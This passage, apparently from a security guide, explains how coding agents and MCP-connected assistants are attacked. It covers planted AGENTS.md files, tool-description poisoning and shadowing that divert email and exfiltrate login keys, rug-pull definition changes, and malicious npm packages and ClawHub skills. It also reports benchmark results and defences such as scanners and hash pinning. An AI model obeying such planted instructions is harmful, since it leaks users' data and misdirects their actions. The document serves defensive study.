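In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) counted 4,429 container images related to ROS, with 74.7 million downloads in total. Well-known, verified publishers accounted for 89.8% of those downloads. The other 10.2%, or 7.6 million, were of about 4,400 images from other publishers. The team also found 5,322 code repositories belonging to 3,636 owners, with only 76 marked as official. More than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

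Shen and colleagues stress that none of this implies malice. A repository with three stars may be the work of a careful graduate student with an unusual robot. The counts show how many separate people a robot's owner might be relying on, and that most downloads still come from a few publishers the owner can identify. A hospital could reasonably start by listing the images that come from anyone else.

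### Files that an agent reads automatically

An inventory that lists every package can still omit a text file that controls the agent. Many coding agents check their starting folder for a file of standing instructions, often named `AGENTS.md`, and add it to the model's context. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, but the agent may also follow one that a stranger wrote.

Forever Security, a company whose software monitors coding agents, found such a file on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but led an agent to try to install a malicious npm package, which Forever's software blocked. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems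 prompt the user for approval before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

The company then tested the file on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When a user opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Codex also changed its settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command too.

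For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file. The file described a settings change as part of a company's internal network, and Claude Code made the change in about 50% of tests. The agent then sent its requests, and the token that keeps the user logged in, to a server the researchers controlled. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run their own code in the same session. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the rates measure two different attacks, so they don't directly compare the products.

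Both attacks depend on someone starting an agent in the wrong folder. About half of Forever's customers appear to do this, based on its data, though companies that pay to monitor their agents may use them more heavily than most. The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The researchers advise users never to start an agent in Downloads, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers.

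The article includes no response from either company, but vendors have answered related reports. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers separate research by Forever, which found that opening one file from a malicious project in a coding tool's built-in browser could expose the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products first ask the user whether to trust the project's folder. Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman of Forever says users always choose "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. If he is right, an inventory's owner can infer very little about who wrote a folder's contents from the fact that a user trusted it.

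An installed package can also write an instruction file. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a compromised code library that detected Codex and created an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions to slow down the user's programs and hide the change. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. That is reasonable because the library could already run its own code, but the file is a separate component that may remain after someone removes the library.

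In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) make such files easier to search for by sorting them according to whether they start commands, give the agent instructions, connect it to outside services or extend the program it runs in. Among files submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, they found two settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to third parties instead of Anthropic. They recommend a written policy on which files of these kinds a project may contain, with a review before anyone adds one.

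Agents also read files that no company can list in advance, because the files are on other people's websites. Some sites publish an `llms.txt` file to guide language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 of these files and found 120 that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that would report back when run. Within an hour, one reported back from a computer at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more reports followed. For such files, the inventory can instead record which websites the agent may read and whether it may install what they recommend.

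### Drawing the data flows

Security engineers use a data flow diagram to show how a change in one part of a system can reach another, which a list doesn't show. Its boxes represent people, outside services, running programs and stored data, and its arrows represent the data that passes between them. A line called a trust boundary encloses the parts under the same control. Each arrow that crosses it marks a place where someone outside can influence the system or receive data from it.

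Nagaraja and colleagues draw two trust boundaries for their robot, one around the nearby server and one around the robot. The cloud model and the external camera are outside both. The server's boundary contains five programs and three data stores, which hold the notes on the current task, the library of tools and skills, and the stored prompts and rules. The table below applies their six boundary crossings to the delivery to Station 101.

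| Crossing | Data for the delivery | A possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | The nurse's order and the robot's status | Someone logs in with a stolen password |
| Server and cloud model | The prompt and the plan | A false server returns its own plan |
| External camera and server | Video of the corridor | Someone substitutes another video |
| Outside information services and either the server or the cloud model | A map of the ward | A map note says to ignore obstacles |
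| Server and robot | Commands and sensor readings | Someone replays an old command |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement and sensing | A misleading sign changes the route |

At each crossing, Nagaraja and colleagues apply the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. All six can affect a running program, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data in transit. At the link between server and robot, the hospital would ask whether someone could alter, read or block a command.

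The team then traces attacks across several crossings. In one attack, the cloud model calls an outside service while making a plan, and the service's reply contains hostile instructions. The model sends the resulting plan back to the hospital's server, which has no record of the call. A hospital that lists only the tools on its own server would miss this service, so the inventory also needs an entry for every tool the model's provider runs.

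The six crossings don't include software updates. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude tampering with the model's supply chain and assume that the attacker starts without privileged access to the machines. Anyone worried about supply-chain attacks should therefore add each publisher in the inventory to the diagram, with an arrow for installations and updates. The arrow from the motor board's maker goes to the robot without passing through the nurse, the server or the model.

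Published catalogues of attacks can help a team think of what could go wrong at each arrow. OWASP, a non-profit that produces free security guidance, has a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. Besides prompt injection, the list includes improper output handling, such as sending the robot a planned speed without checking that it is safe. It also includes excessive agency, such as letting the model use a skill that the delivery doesn't require. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK for conventional computer attacks and ATLAS for attacks on machine learning.

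Nagaraja and colleagues needed all three catalogues to describe the threats to the wireless link alone. ATT&CK covers an intruder who intercepts or replays commands, ATLAS covers sensor data altered to mislead the vision software, and OWASP's list for language models covers the unsafe plan. A hospital that used only OWASP's list could check every plan and still leave the wireless link unprotected.

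## Checking tool definitions and detecting later changes

The office assistant's model reads the `send_email` definition before every request, and the mail server's publisher can rewrite that definition at any time. A dishonest publisher can include instructions for the model from the start, or add them after the employee's company has approved a harmless version. The company therefore needs to review the definition for such instructions before approving it and to detect any later changes.

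### How a description can steer an agent

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a warning that the agent-security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025. Its researchers built an MCP server with a single tool, which added two numbers, and connected it to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with an AI agent. The tool's code only did the addition, but the tool's description contained instructions to read some private files first, including a login key, pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed the instructions and sent the files to the researchers' server.

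Luca Beurer-Kellner, who wrote the warning with Marc Fischer, argues that developers treat tool descriptions as passive documentation when they work as part of the model's prompt. Models learn to follow the instructions in harmless descriptions, so they may also follow malicious ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, adds that language models tend to trust any text that sounds convincing. This makes them easy targets for a confused-deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate powers on the attacker's behalf.

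The user may have no chance to notice. In April 2025, Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but it displayed a simplified name, and even the expanded view left out the login key that the agent was about to send. Cursor may have changed its display since then. According to Invariant Labs, many clients (the programs that connect to MCP servers) at the time didn't properly show or check the descriptions they passed to the model.

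In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description falsely said that the email tool had to send all mail to a certain address. The agent sent every message to that address, even when the user named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing.

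Because of shadowing, the office assistant's company can't judge its mail tool by that tool's definition alone. Suppose the company adds a calendar server whose description includes a rule about addressing mail. When an employee asks the assistant to write to Dana, the model follows that rule and calls the genuine `send_email` with the wrong address. The mail server executes the call as written. The calendar tool never runs, so the log lists only a trusted tool from a trusted publisher.

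If a model reads *n* tool definitions together, each can influence how the model uses the other *n* − 1 tools. This gives *n*(*n* − 1) possible influences, or 380 for 20 tools.

### How often models follow poisoned definitions

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on one client but didn't measure how often it worked. For *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. They wrote the cases with help from language models and checked each one by hand. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool definition, which the researchers placed in the system prompt beside the server's genuine tools. They recorded which tools the model called and counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

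The cases cover three kinds of attack. In the first, a poisoned definition imitates a tool the user asks for directly, such as a clock, and diverts the model to a different tool. In the second, it imitates a background check that supposedly must run before a related task, such as creating a file. In the third, it adds a rule that changes one parameter of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks of the third kind worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. They may be harder for a model to detect because only one value differs from the call the user wanted.

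Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, making 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, at 5.1%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are for an older generation.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its table lists 224, 548 and 725 cases for the three kinds of attack, which add up to 1,497 instead of the stated 1,348. The extra 149 cases would hardly change the finding that the weakness is widespread, but the averages may not be accurate to the decimal places given.

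Few attacks failed because the model refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. In most failed attacks, the model carried out the user's request as if the poisoned instruction weren't there. In another 18.9% of failed attacks, the model was misled but called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, but a company would be unlikely to consider it a successful defence. If the 18.9% figure holds across all 20 settings, the poisoned definition influenced the model in almost half of the tests.

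Wang and colleagues conclude that existing safety training doesn't work against this attack. The low refusal rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that doesn't refuse an instruction may still ignore it. The model may have learned to distrust the instruction or may have lost track of it, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. But a model that silently ignores a poisoned definition leaves it in place, and nobody learns that it needs to be removed.

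The attack then gets another chance with the next request. If each relevant request has a probability *p* of triggering the attacker's action, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* requests is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one successful attack reaches 64% after 20 requests. Repeated attempts with the same text and model aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower. Still, a model that resists 95% of attempts may not protect an assistant that sends mail all day.

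### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues report that more capable models were often easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. Alibaba's Qwen3 model family provides the best test of this because the researchers ran four sizes of it with reasoning on and off.

| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
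| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made models of every size more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points, but size itself had no consistent effect. The paper supports its claim by comparing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 8-billion one. However, the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between companies are no clearer. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, followed poisoned definitions in 70.2% of cases, against 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

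In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same claim based on different evidence. They ran real tools, benign and malicious, then checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, such as changing a file. Their 2,000 cases combine 65 user tasks with 12 types of attack, which use tool names, descriptions, parameters, results and retrieved documents. Across ten models, the average attack success rate was 40.35%.

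In this benchmark, models that completed more of the users' tasks also tended to carry out more of the attackers'. The correlation between the two rates in the published results is about 0.8. Part of this is unavoidable, because an attack that requires a tool call can't succeed against a model that is bad at calling tools. But a buyer who wants a useful model doesn't have to accept the worst security, because GPT-5 is an exception to the pattern. It completed 84% of its tasks and carried out 37% of the attacks, which is below the average for all models, while DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86% of its tasks and carried out 61% of the attacks.

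Zhang and colleagues combine the two results in a single score for choosing between models:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

PUA is the share of user tasks completed while under attack, ASR is the attack success rate, and NRP is net resilient performance. GPT-5 scores 53% and DeepSeek-V3.1 34%. NRP combines PUA and ASR by multiplication, which treats a lost task and a successful attack as roughly comparable. That may suit an assistant that summarizes meeting minutes, but not one that pays invoices.

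The success rate depends heavily on the form of the attack. When the researchers added an unrelated instruction to a tool's description, the attack succeeded 20.21% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini followed such instructions in only 2.62% of cases, but it followed 61.8% of the poisoned definitions in MCPTox, where each instruction came with a situation in which to follow it and a reason to do so. A low attack success rate on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model resists such attacks in general.

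GPT-5 obeyed malicious instructions in 48.85% of cases when they were in a tool's description, but about 1% of the time or less when they were in a tool's result, whether they posed as an error message or as a message from the user. Its developers may have trained it to distrust results but still rely on definitions, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

In the most successful single attack in MCP Security Bench, the tool's parameters include one for information the tool doesn't need, such as the name of the language model, and the model supplies it. The attack worked in 76.5% of cases on average, and in 98.75% for GPT-5. It needs no malicious instruction in the tool's description, so anyone checking a definition has to read the parameters as carefully as the description.

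### Results for 2026 models

The problem persists in newer models. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a reduced set of MCPTox cases, including Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. All the cases try to change one parameter of a call.

With no other defence, Qwen3.8-27B followed 73% to 77% of the crudest poisoned definitions. These add a malicious instruction to an accurate description, and mark that instruction as important or tell the model to ignore earlier instructions. Such wording has circulated for years, and a person reading the definition would spot it at once.

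GPT-5.6 Luna looks much better against some attacks than others. Three automatic attack generators got a changed parameter past both the model and a set of scanners in 4% to 9% of cases. A fourth succeeded in 56%. A developer who had tested only the first three would have greatly overestimated the model's security. The study includes no Claude or Gemini model, and some tests contain as few as 16 cases, so it doesn't settle which current model is safest.

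Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B to disregard poisoned definitions. The success rate of one crude attack fell from 82.1% to 6.7%, and that of another fell from 75.6% to 33.3%. The model's general knowledge didn't suffer, but it chose the right tool for only 78.0% of honest requests, down from 93.3%, and a company would notice errors that frequent.

### Reviewing a definition before approval

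The easiest step in a review is to remove tools that the assistant doesn't need. Microsoft's incident-response team (2026) recommends turning off the setting that allows all of a server's tools and enabling only the necessary ones. If the office assistant goes from 20 tools to eight, the reviewer has fewer definitions to read, and the number of possible influences between definitions falls from 380 to 56.

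Next, a reviewer should read the full text of each remaining definition exactly as the host will pass it to the model, not just the short summary in a catalogue or confirmation window. This includes the name, the description, every parameter and its description, and any other text from the server that the model will receive. It's safest to view the text without formatting and with invisible characters displayed, because a page's layout can hide text from the reviewer that the model will still receive.

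A definition deserves suspicion if it

- mentions a tool other than its own, or lays down a rule for all tools
- asks for files or data that the tool's job doesn't require
- asks the model to keep something from the user
- threatens that something will break if the model doesn't comply.

Some legitimate definitions will fail these tests. A tool for editing files may reasonably require the model to open the file with a companion tool first. The reviewer then has to find out whether the companion tool belongs to the same server and why the rule exists. If the publisher can't explain a strange sentence in the definition, the company can leave the tool out.

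Microsoft recommends that every third-party server have a documented owner within the company before anyone uses it in production. The same guidance describes a finance team whose service owner had approved a server without a separate security review, which is a risk because someone who wants a tool to work may misjudge whether it is safe.

#### Limits on length

A poisoned definition has to fit an honest description and a malicious instruction into the same text, so limiting its length makes the attack harder. Dai and colleagues tested this on cases from MCP Security Bench by restricting attack generators that normally produce very long descriptions to about 70 tokens. Averaged over eight models, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 72.7% to 45.5% for one generator, from 52.3% to 24.1% for another and from 56.3% to 31.3% for a third.

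The limit did not help every model. All three generators did slightly better against GPT-5.6 Luna with the short descriptions, though the differences were only one to three cases out of 16 and may be chance.

Products' actual limits are also much looser than 70 tokens. Dai and colleagues give OpenAI's maximum as 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens, and cite advice for Google's Chrome browser to warn users about descriptions over 500 characters, or about 125 tokens. The long descriptions in the study averaged between 307 and 805 tokens, so either threshold would catch most of them. The crude attacks that fooled Qwen3.8-27B averaged between 94 and 109 tokens and would usually pass both.

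A company can set a tighter length limit for each tool. A definition of 100 tokens is long for a mail tool that can be described accurately in 20, but a complicated database tool may need that many. Rereading an unusually long definition is safer than cutting it off automatically, which might remove a warning that the model needs.

#### Scanners

A scanner is a program that searches tool definitions for signs of injected instructions. Dai and colleagues tested five, including commercial products from Cisco and Snyk. The table shows how many poisoned definitions from the reduced MCPTox set each scanner flagged, for two crude kinds of wording, and how often each scanner flagged harmless definitions.

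| Scanner | Instruction marked as important | Demand to ignore earlier instructions | Harmless definitions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco MCP Scan | 17.3% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Protect AI | 33.3% | 88.0% | 1.3% |
| MCP-Shield | 100.0% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 2.7% | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 44.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| At least one of the five | 100.0% | 100.0% | at most 5.2% |

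MCP-Shield and PromptGuard 2 each caught every definition with one kind of wording and almost none with the other. A company that tested either scanner only on the kind it catches could wrongly conclude that it works well. Together, the five scanners caught every definition of both kinds. The number of false alarms is tolerable, at about one at most for an assistant with 20 tools.

The combination of scanners did considerably worse against less obvious wording. For five of the attack generators in the study, between 37% and 64% of the descriptions triggered an alarm from at least one scanner. Dai and colleagues show that an attacker who optimizes a description can often get it past both length limits and scanners. Human review is therefore still needed after a clean scan, although even a careful reviewer may miss a description that reads like ordinary documentation.

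Making scanners stricter isn't a simple fix, because they may also flag harmless definitions. The researchers excluded a sixth scanner, DataSentinel, because it flagged between 85.5% and 100% of harmless definitions. It searches for instructions, which harmless definitions also contain in large numbers.

Defences designed for poisoned documents also work poorly against poisoned tool definitions. One of them repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, to bring the model back to its task. With Qwen3.8-27B, this lowered the success rate of the instruction marked as important only from 77.4% to 76.2%. The host puts tool definitions in the system prompt, which this defence does not treat as untrusted. Another defence runs the task a second time without the user's request and checks whether the model still makes the same call. It lowered the rate to 70.2%.

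A filter can also check the conversation while the agent works. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model trained to recognize risky exchanges between agents and MCP tools. It reduced average attack success in their benchmark from 40.35% to 28.69%, but task completion also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. With GPT-5, task completion fell by 14 percentage points, while attack success fell by less than four. Blocking a call because of a suspicious parameter can stop the legitimate task along with the attack.

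#### Separating servers

A calendar server can't influence the use of `send_email` if its definitions never enter the same context as that tool. The company could run the calendar tools in one agent and the mail tools in another, each with its own model context. If it divided 20 tools equally among four agents, the number of ways one tool's definition could influence the use of another would fall from 380 to 80.

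Separation works best for tasks that need only one group of tools. If the employee wants to mail Dana a list of free afternoons, the calendar agent has to pass the dates to the mail agent. Passing them as free text would give the calendar server another chance to include instructions. A list of dates in a fixed format leaves much less room for that, and ordinary code can check it.

Invariant Labs likewise recommends stricter boundaries and control over the data that passes between servers, and mentions its own product as one way to do this. Beurer-Kellner compares the idea to the rules that stop one website from interfering with another in the same browser. He would also prefer future protocols to describe a tool's abilities in a structured form that leaves less to the model's interpretation. A hospital robot's functions are already closer to this, since they can limit the destination to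 a fixed list of stations. But if a supplier adds a free-text description to each function, the robot's planner is open to the same attack as the office assistant.

A model may still follow a deceptive tool definition after the company takes these steps, so the company also needs to limit what a misled model can do.

### When a definition changes after approval

All this work applies only to the text that the reviewer read. An MCP server supplies its definitions each time the host asks for them, so its publisher can replace a harmless definition after the company has approved it. This is often called a rug pull, and cloned skills that later turned malicious follow the same pattern. A developer can publish a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it and then change a few sentences in its definition. As Beurer-Kellner points out, the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to install something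 suspicious.

Microsoft describes how a changed tool description could compromise a finance team's agent that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can read the company's list of approved suppliers and send email. It also checks bank details through a third-party server that the team has approved for production. Someone then updates the description of the server's tool but leaves its name and user-facing summary unchanged. The new description contains hidden instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next bank-details check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

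An analyst later asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent uses the analyst's permissions to collect the invoices, then sends the summary to a server the company has already approved. The server returns a believable answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Each step is a normal action for this agent, so the company's monitoring may not raise an alarm. Microsoft doesn't name a company this happened to, but it reports seeing the techniques used against a growing range of business agents in 2026.

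Whether a change to a tool's description takes effect immediately depends on the client. Microsoft says the new description goes live without further review in configurations where a change doesn't trigger a new approval. It recommends giving a changed description the same review as a change to the agent's system prompt. That seems right, because the model receives both as instructions, and few companies would let a supplier edit their system prompt without review.

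The protocol helps the host learn about changes but leaves most of the judgement to the people who build and run it. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires that users explicitly consent to and understand all access to their data. Users can't really understand what access a tool description will lead to if they can't see it, and their approval of an earlier description isn't informed consent to a changed one.

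According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current version of the protocol no longer keeps a session between client and server, and a list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next. Servers should also return an unchanged set of tools in the same order every time (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This rule exists mainly to help caching, but it also makes it easier to compare a server's current list with an earlier one.

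A server may still vary its tool list according to the credentials sent with the request, so that each user receives only the tools they have permission to use. A reviewer logged in as an administrator may therefore see different definitions from those sent to an employee's assistant. The host should check the list it receives when it connects with the employee's own credentials. A malicious server could also ignore these rules and send a clean definition to anyone who looks like a reviewer.

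The lifetime attached to each tool list determines only when the host refreshes it, not whether the new text is acceptable. A server can notify the host that its tools have changed, which helps if the publisher is honest, but an attacker has no reason to send that notification.

The current version also puts the method and tool names outside the body of each request, where a company's network equipment can read them more easily. The company could use these names to block unapproved tools. In Microsoft's scenario, this check would let the call through because the tool still has its approved name.

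### Pinning a definition by its hash

Invariant Labs recommends that clients pin tools and their descriptions, which means accepting only the exact content that somebody reviewed. A host can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a text of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always has the same hash, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

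Take the mail tool from the office assistant. After the review, the host puts the definition into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces:

```json
{"description":"Sends a message from the employee's account.","name":"send_email","parameters":{"body":"text","recipient":"email address"}}
```

A real definition has more fields, and the host should include all of them. A hash of the description alone wouldn't change if the publisher added a parameter asking for the employee's files. If *d*₀ is the approved definition, *C* the step that puts it into standard form and *H* the hash function, the host stores

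$$h_0 = H(C(d_0))$$

along with the identity of the server, the date and the reviewer's name. Whenever it fetches a definition *d* from that server, it calculates *H*(*C*(*d*)) and compares the result with *h*₀. This has to happen before the text enters the model's context. A check that runs afterwards may report the attack correctly while the model is already following it.

The table follows the definition through two weeks, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

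| Day | What the host receives | Hash | What the host does |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | The definition that the reviewer approved | `4e9a` | Stores the hash and enables the tool |
| 3 | The same definition, with its fields in a different order | `4e9a` | Continues, because the standard form is identical |
| 7 | A description with one additional sentence | `b27c` | Disables the tool and requests a review |
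| 8 | The approved description, with an additional optional parameter | `91f0` | Disables the tool and requests a review |
| 10 | The original definition again | `4e9a` | Matches the approval, but keeps the tool disabled until someone explains the changes |
| 14 | The original definition, plus a new tool called `forward_email` | `4e9a` for the old tool, none on record for the new one | Leaves the new tool disabled until someone reviews it |

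On day 7, the host could keep giving the model the old description instead of disabling the tool. The model wouldn't see the new sentence, but the publisher may have changed the server's code at the same time. Disabling the tool is safer when it can send mail or move a robot. A company might prefer to keep a tool running if it only looks up the weather.

The reviewer should receive the old and new texts with the differences marked. Reading one new sentence takes a minute, and a malicious addition is much easier to find among marked changes than in a complete definition. Harmless edits also need review, so if each of 20 tools changes its wording once a month, somebody has to review about one change every working day. People who review a harmless edit every day may start approving edits without reading them, which is another reason to keep the number of tools small.

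Because of shadowing, hashing each tool separately isn't enough. Suppose the company approves a calendar server for one assistant and a mail server for another, and then someone connects both to a third. Every definition still matches its approved hash, but nobody has reviewed the combination. The host can detect this by also hashing the sorted list of servers, tools and individual hashes in use. Adding any tool changes this combined hash and triggers a review of how the new definition might affect the others.

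The stored hashes also need protection. An agent that can edit its own settings might also be able to edit a list of approved hashes saved beside them. The company should keep the list where neither the agent nor the servers can write to it, and use ordinary code to compare the hashes.

#### What a signature adds

A hash shows that a text hasn't changed since the review, and a digital signature can also show who wrote it. The publisher calculates the definition's hash and signs it with a private key that only the publisher should have. The host verifies the signature with the matching public key. If a hosting company, a catalogue operator or someone on the network has altered the definition since it was signed, the verification fails.

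A signature is particularly useful at the first installation, when the company has no earlier hash to compare. When the definition changes on day 7, a valid signature also shows that the change came from someone with the publisher's key, so the reviewer can focus on what the new sentence does. Beurer-Kellner suggests allowing only tools from verified or signed sources.

A company should be careful about accepting signed updates automatically. In a rug pull, the publisher is the attacker or has sold the tool to the attacker, so the malicious definition can have a valid signature. A thief who has copied the private key can also sign a malicious definition. If the host checked only the signature, it would enable the changed tool on day 7 instead of waiting for the reviewer, as it would with a pinned hash.

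Neither method shows that a definition is harmless. If the reviewer overlooks a malicious sentence on day 1, the host will protect that sentence from changes too. A valid signature would show only who was responsible for the definition, which may help investigators.

Pinning also works only for text that is supposed to stay the same. A tool's results vary between calls, so the host can't compare them with an approved copy, and pinning doesn't protect against malicious instructions in them. The definition doesn't include the server's code, so a publisher can change what `send_email` does without changing the definition's hash or invalidating its signature.

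## Vetting third-party packages, skills and models

Before a company installs a new skill, a downloaded model or the code behind `send_email`, it has to decide whether to accept the component. Which checks are useful depends on how the component could do harm.

Some harmful code acts independently of the model, either in the background during a correct tool call or as soon as someone installs it. The trojanized ROS 2 security package is an example from robotics. Other components contain instructions that do harm when the model or the user follows them. A single skill can contain both harmful code and harmful instructions. Tampered model weights replace the model whose safety training the company relied on.

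### Code that acts without the model

In September 2025, the security company Koi found what it calls the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, `postmark-mcp`, was an npm package that let agents send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's own open-source server and released it under the same name. In version 1.0.16, the publisher added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address.

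Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reprints the code, which shows why no model could have noticed the copy. The tool's parameters cover the recipient, the subject, the body and a few optional fields, none of them for a copy. After sending the mail, the tool returns a message number, the recipient and the subject. The office assistant would have received a correct confirmation that its mail had gone to Dana, with no mention of the copy.

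According to Snyk's timeline, the tool's first version appeared on 15 September and the malicious one by 17 September, so the 15 clean versions that Koi says won users' trust spanned about two days. The public warning came on 25 September, and OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, added an entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a day later.

Outsiders don't know how much mail the publisher received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages a day by guessing that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads it reported represented organizations using the server, each sending 10 to 50 messages a day. The true number of messages could be far lower, because The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads at 1,643, and many of those may have been automated.

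The blind copy went out only when the model called the tool, but a package listed in June 2026 in OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) ran as soon as npm installed it. Its publisher had taken the name of an official MCP server for Postgres, leaving off the prefix that identifies the official publisher. An installation script sent a message containing the computer's name over the internet, so an employee could have triggered this without starting an agent.

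A genuine package can also become harmful. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline, a popular coding agent, on npm. The release's installation script put OpenClaw, another agent, on developers' machines without asking. The release was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw isn't malware, but few companies would want an agent with access to files and a terminal installed without their knowledge. In autumn 2026, developers also faced a fake extension for Claude Code, which exploited a familiar name much as `postmark-mcp` had.

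#### The dispute over commands in MCP configuration

Many MCP servers run on the user's machine. To add one, the user or another program writes a command into the host's configuration, and the host runs that command to start the server. In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether this is a flaw.

OX Security argued that anyone who can influence the configuration can make the host run a command of their choice, whether or not that command starts an MCP server. Because many products are built on the same official software kits, it wanted Anthropic to restrict this behaviour in the kits, so that one change would cover all of them. Anthropic said that the kits work as intended, because a program that starts local servers has to run commands, and that the developers of each product are responsible for what they allow into the configuration.

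Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a configuration file that only the user can edit, since that user can usually run commands anyway. OX Security's argument is stronger for products that accept settings from a web form, a project folder or the agent itself. For example, the planted instruction file that Forever Security tested on Codex got the agent to change settings that later sessions used. Some developers will also forget the check if it is left to each of them.

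A company that uses these products doesn't need to wait for the two sides to agree. It can treat a new configuration entry as the installation of a program and let only approved entries run. Each approval has to include the package's full name and version, because a command such as `npx` can fetch any public package.

### Instructions that lead to harmful software

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, and people often connect it to their mail, calendars and chat accounts. It gets new skills from ClawHub, a marketplace that opened in January 2026. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese computer-security team Antiy CERT, the first malicious skill appeared there on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers released 386 more.

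Koi (2026) discovered the campaign when it audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and named it ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent called Alex helped with the analysis (The Hacker News, 2026), and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

Most of these skills persuaded users to install the malware themselves. Their documentation looked professional and, in the cases Antiy CERT describes, was 500 to 700 lines long. A section on prerequisites told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open and scan. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month to copy saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

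The instructions were aimed mainly at people, but an agent with terminal access could follow them too. Safety training might help if the model reads the instructions and declines to run the command, but not if the user reads the same page and installs the program by hand.

Six skills in Koi's audit used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a line hidden about 180 lines in gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out OpenClaw's configuration file, which holds the keys to the owner's paid AI services. The harmful part of all three was code, so a reviewer who read only the instructions would have missed it.

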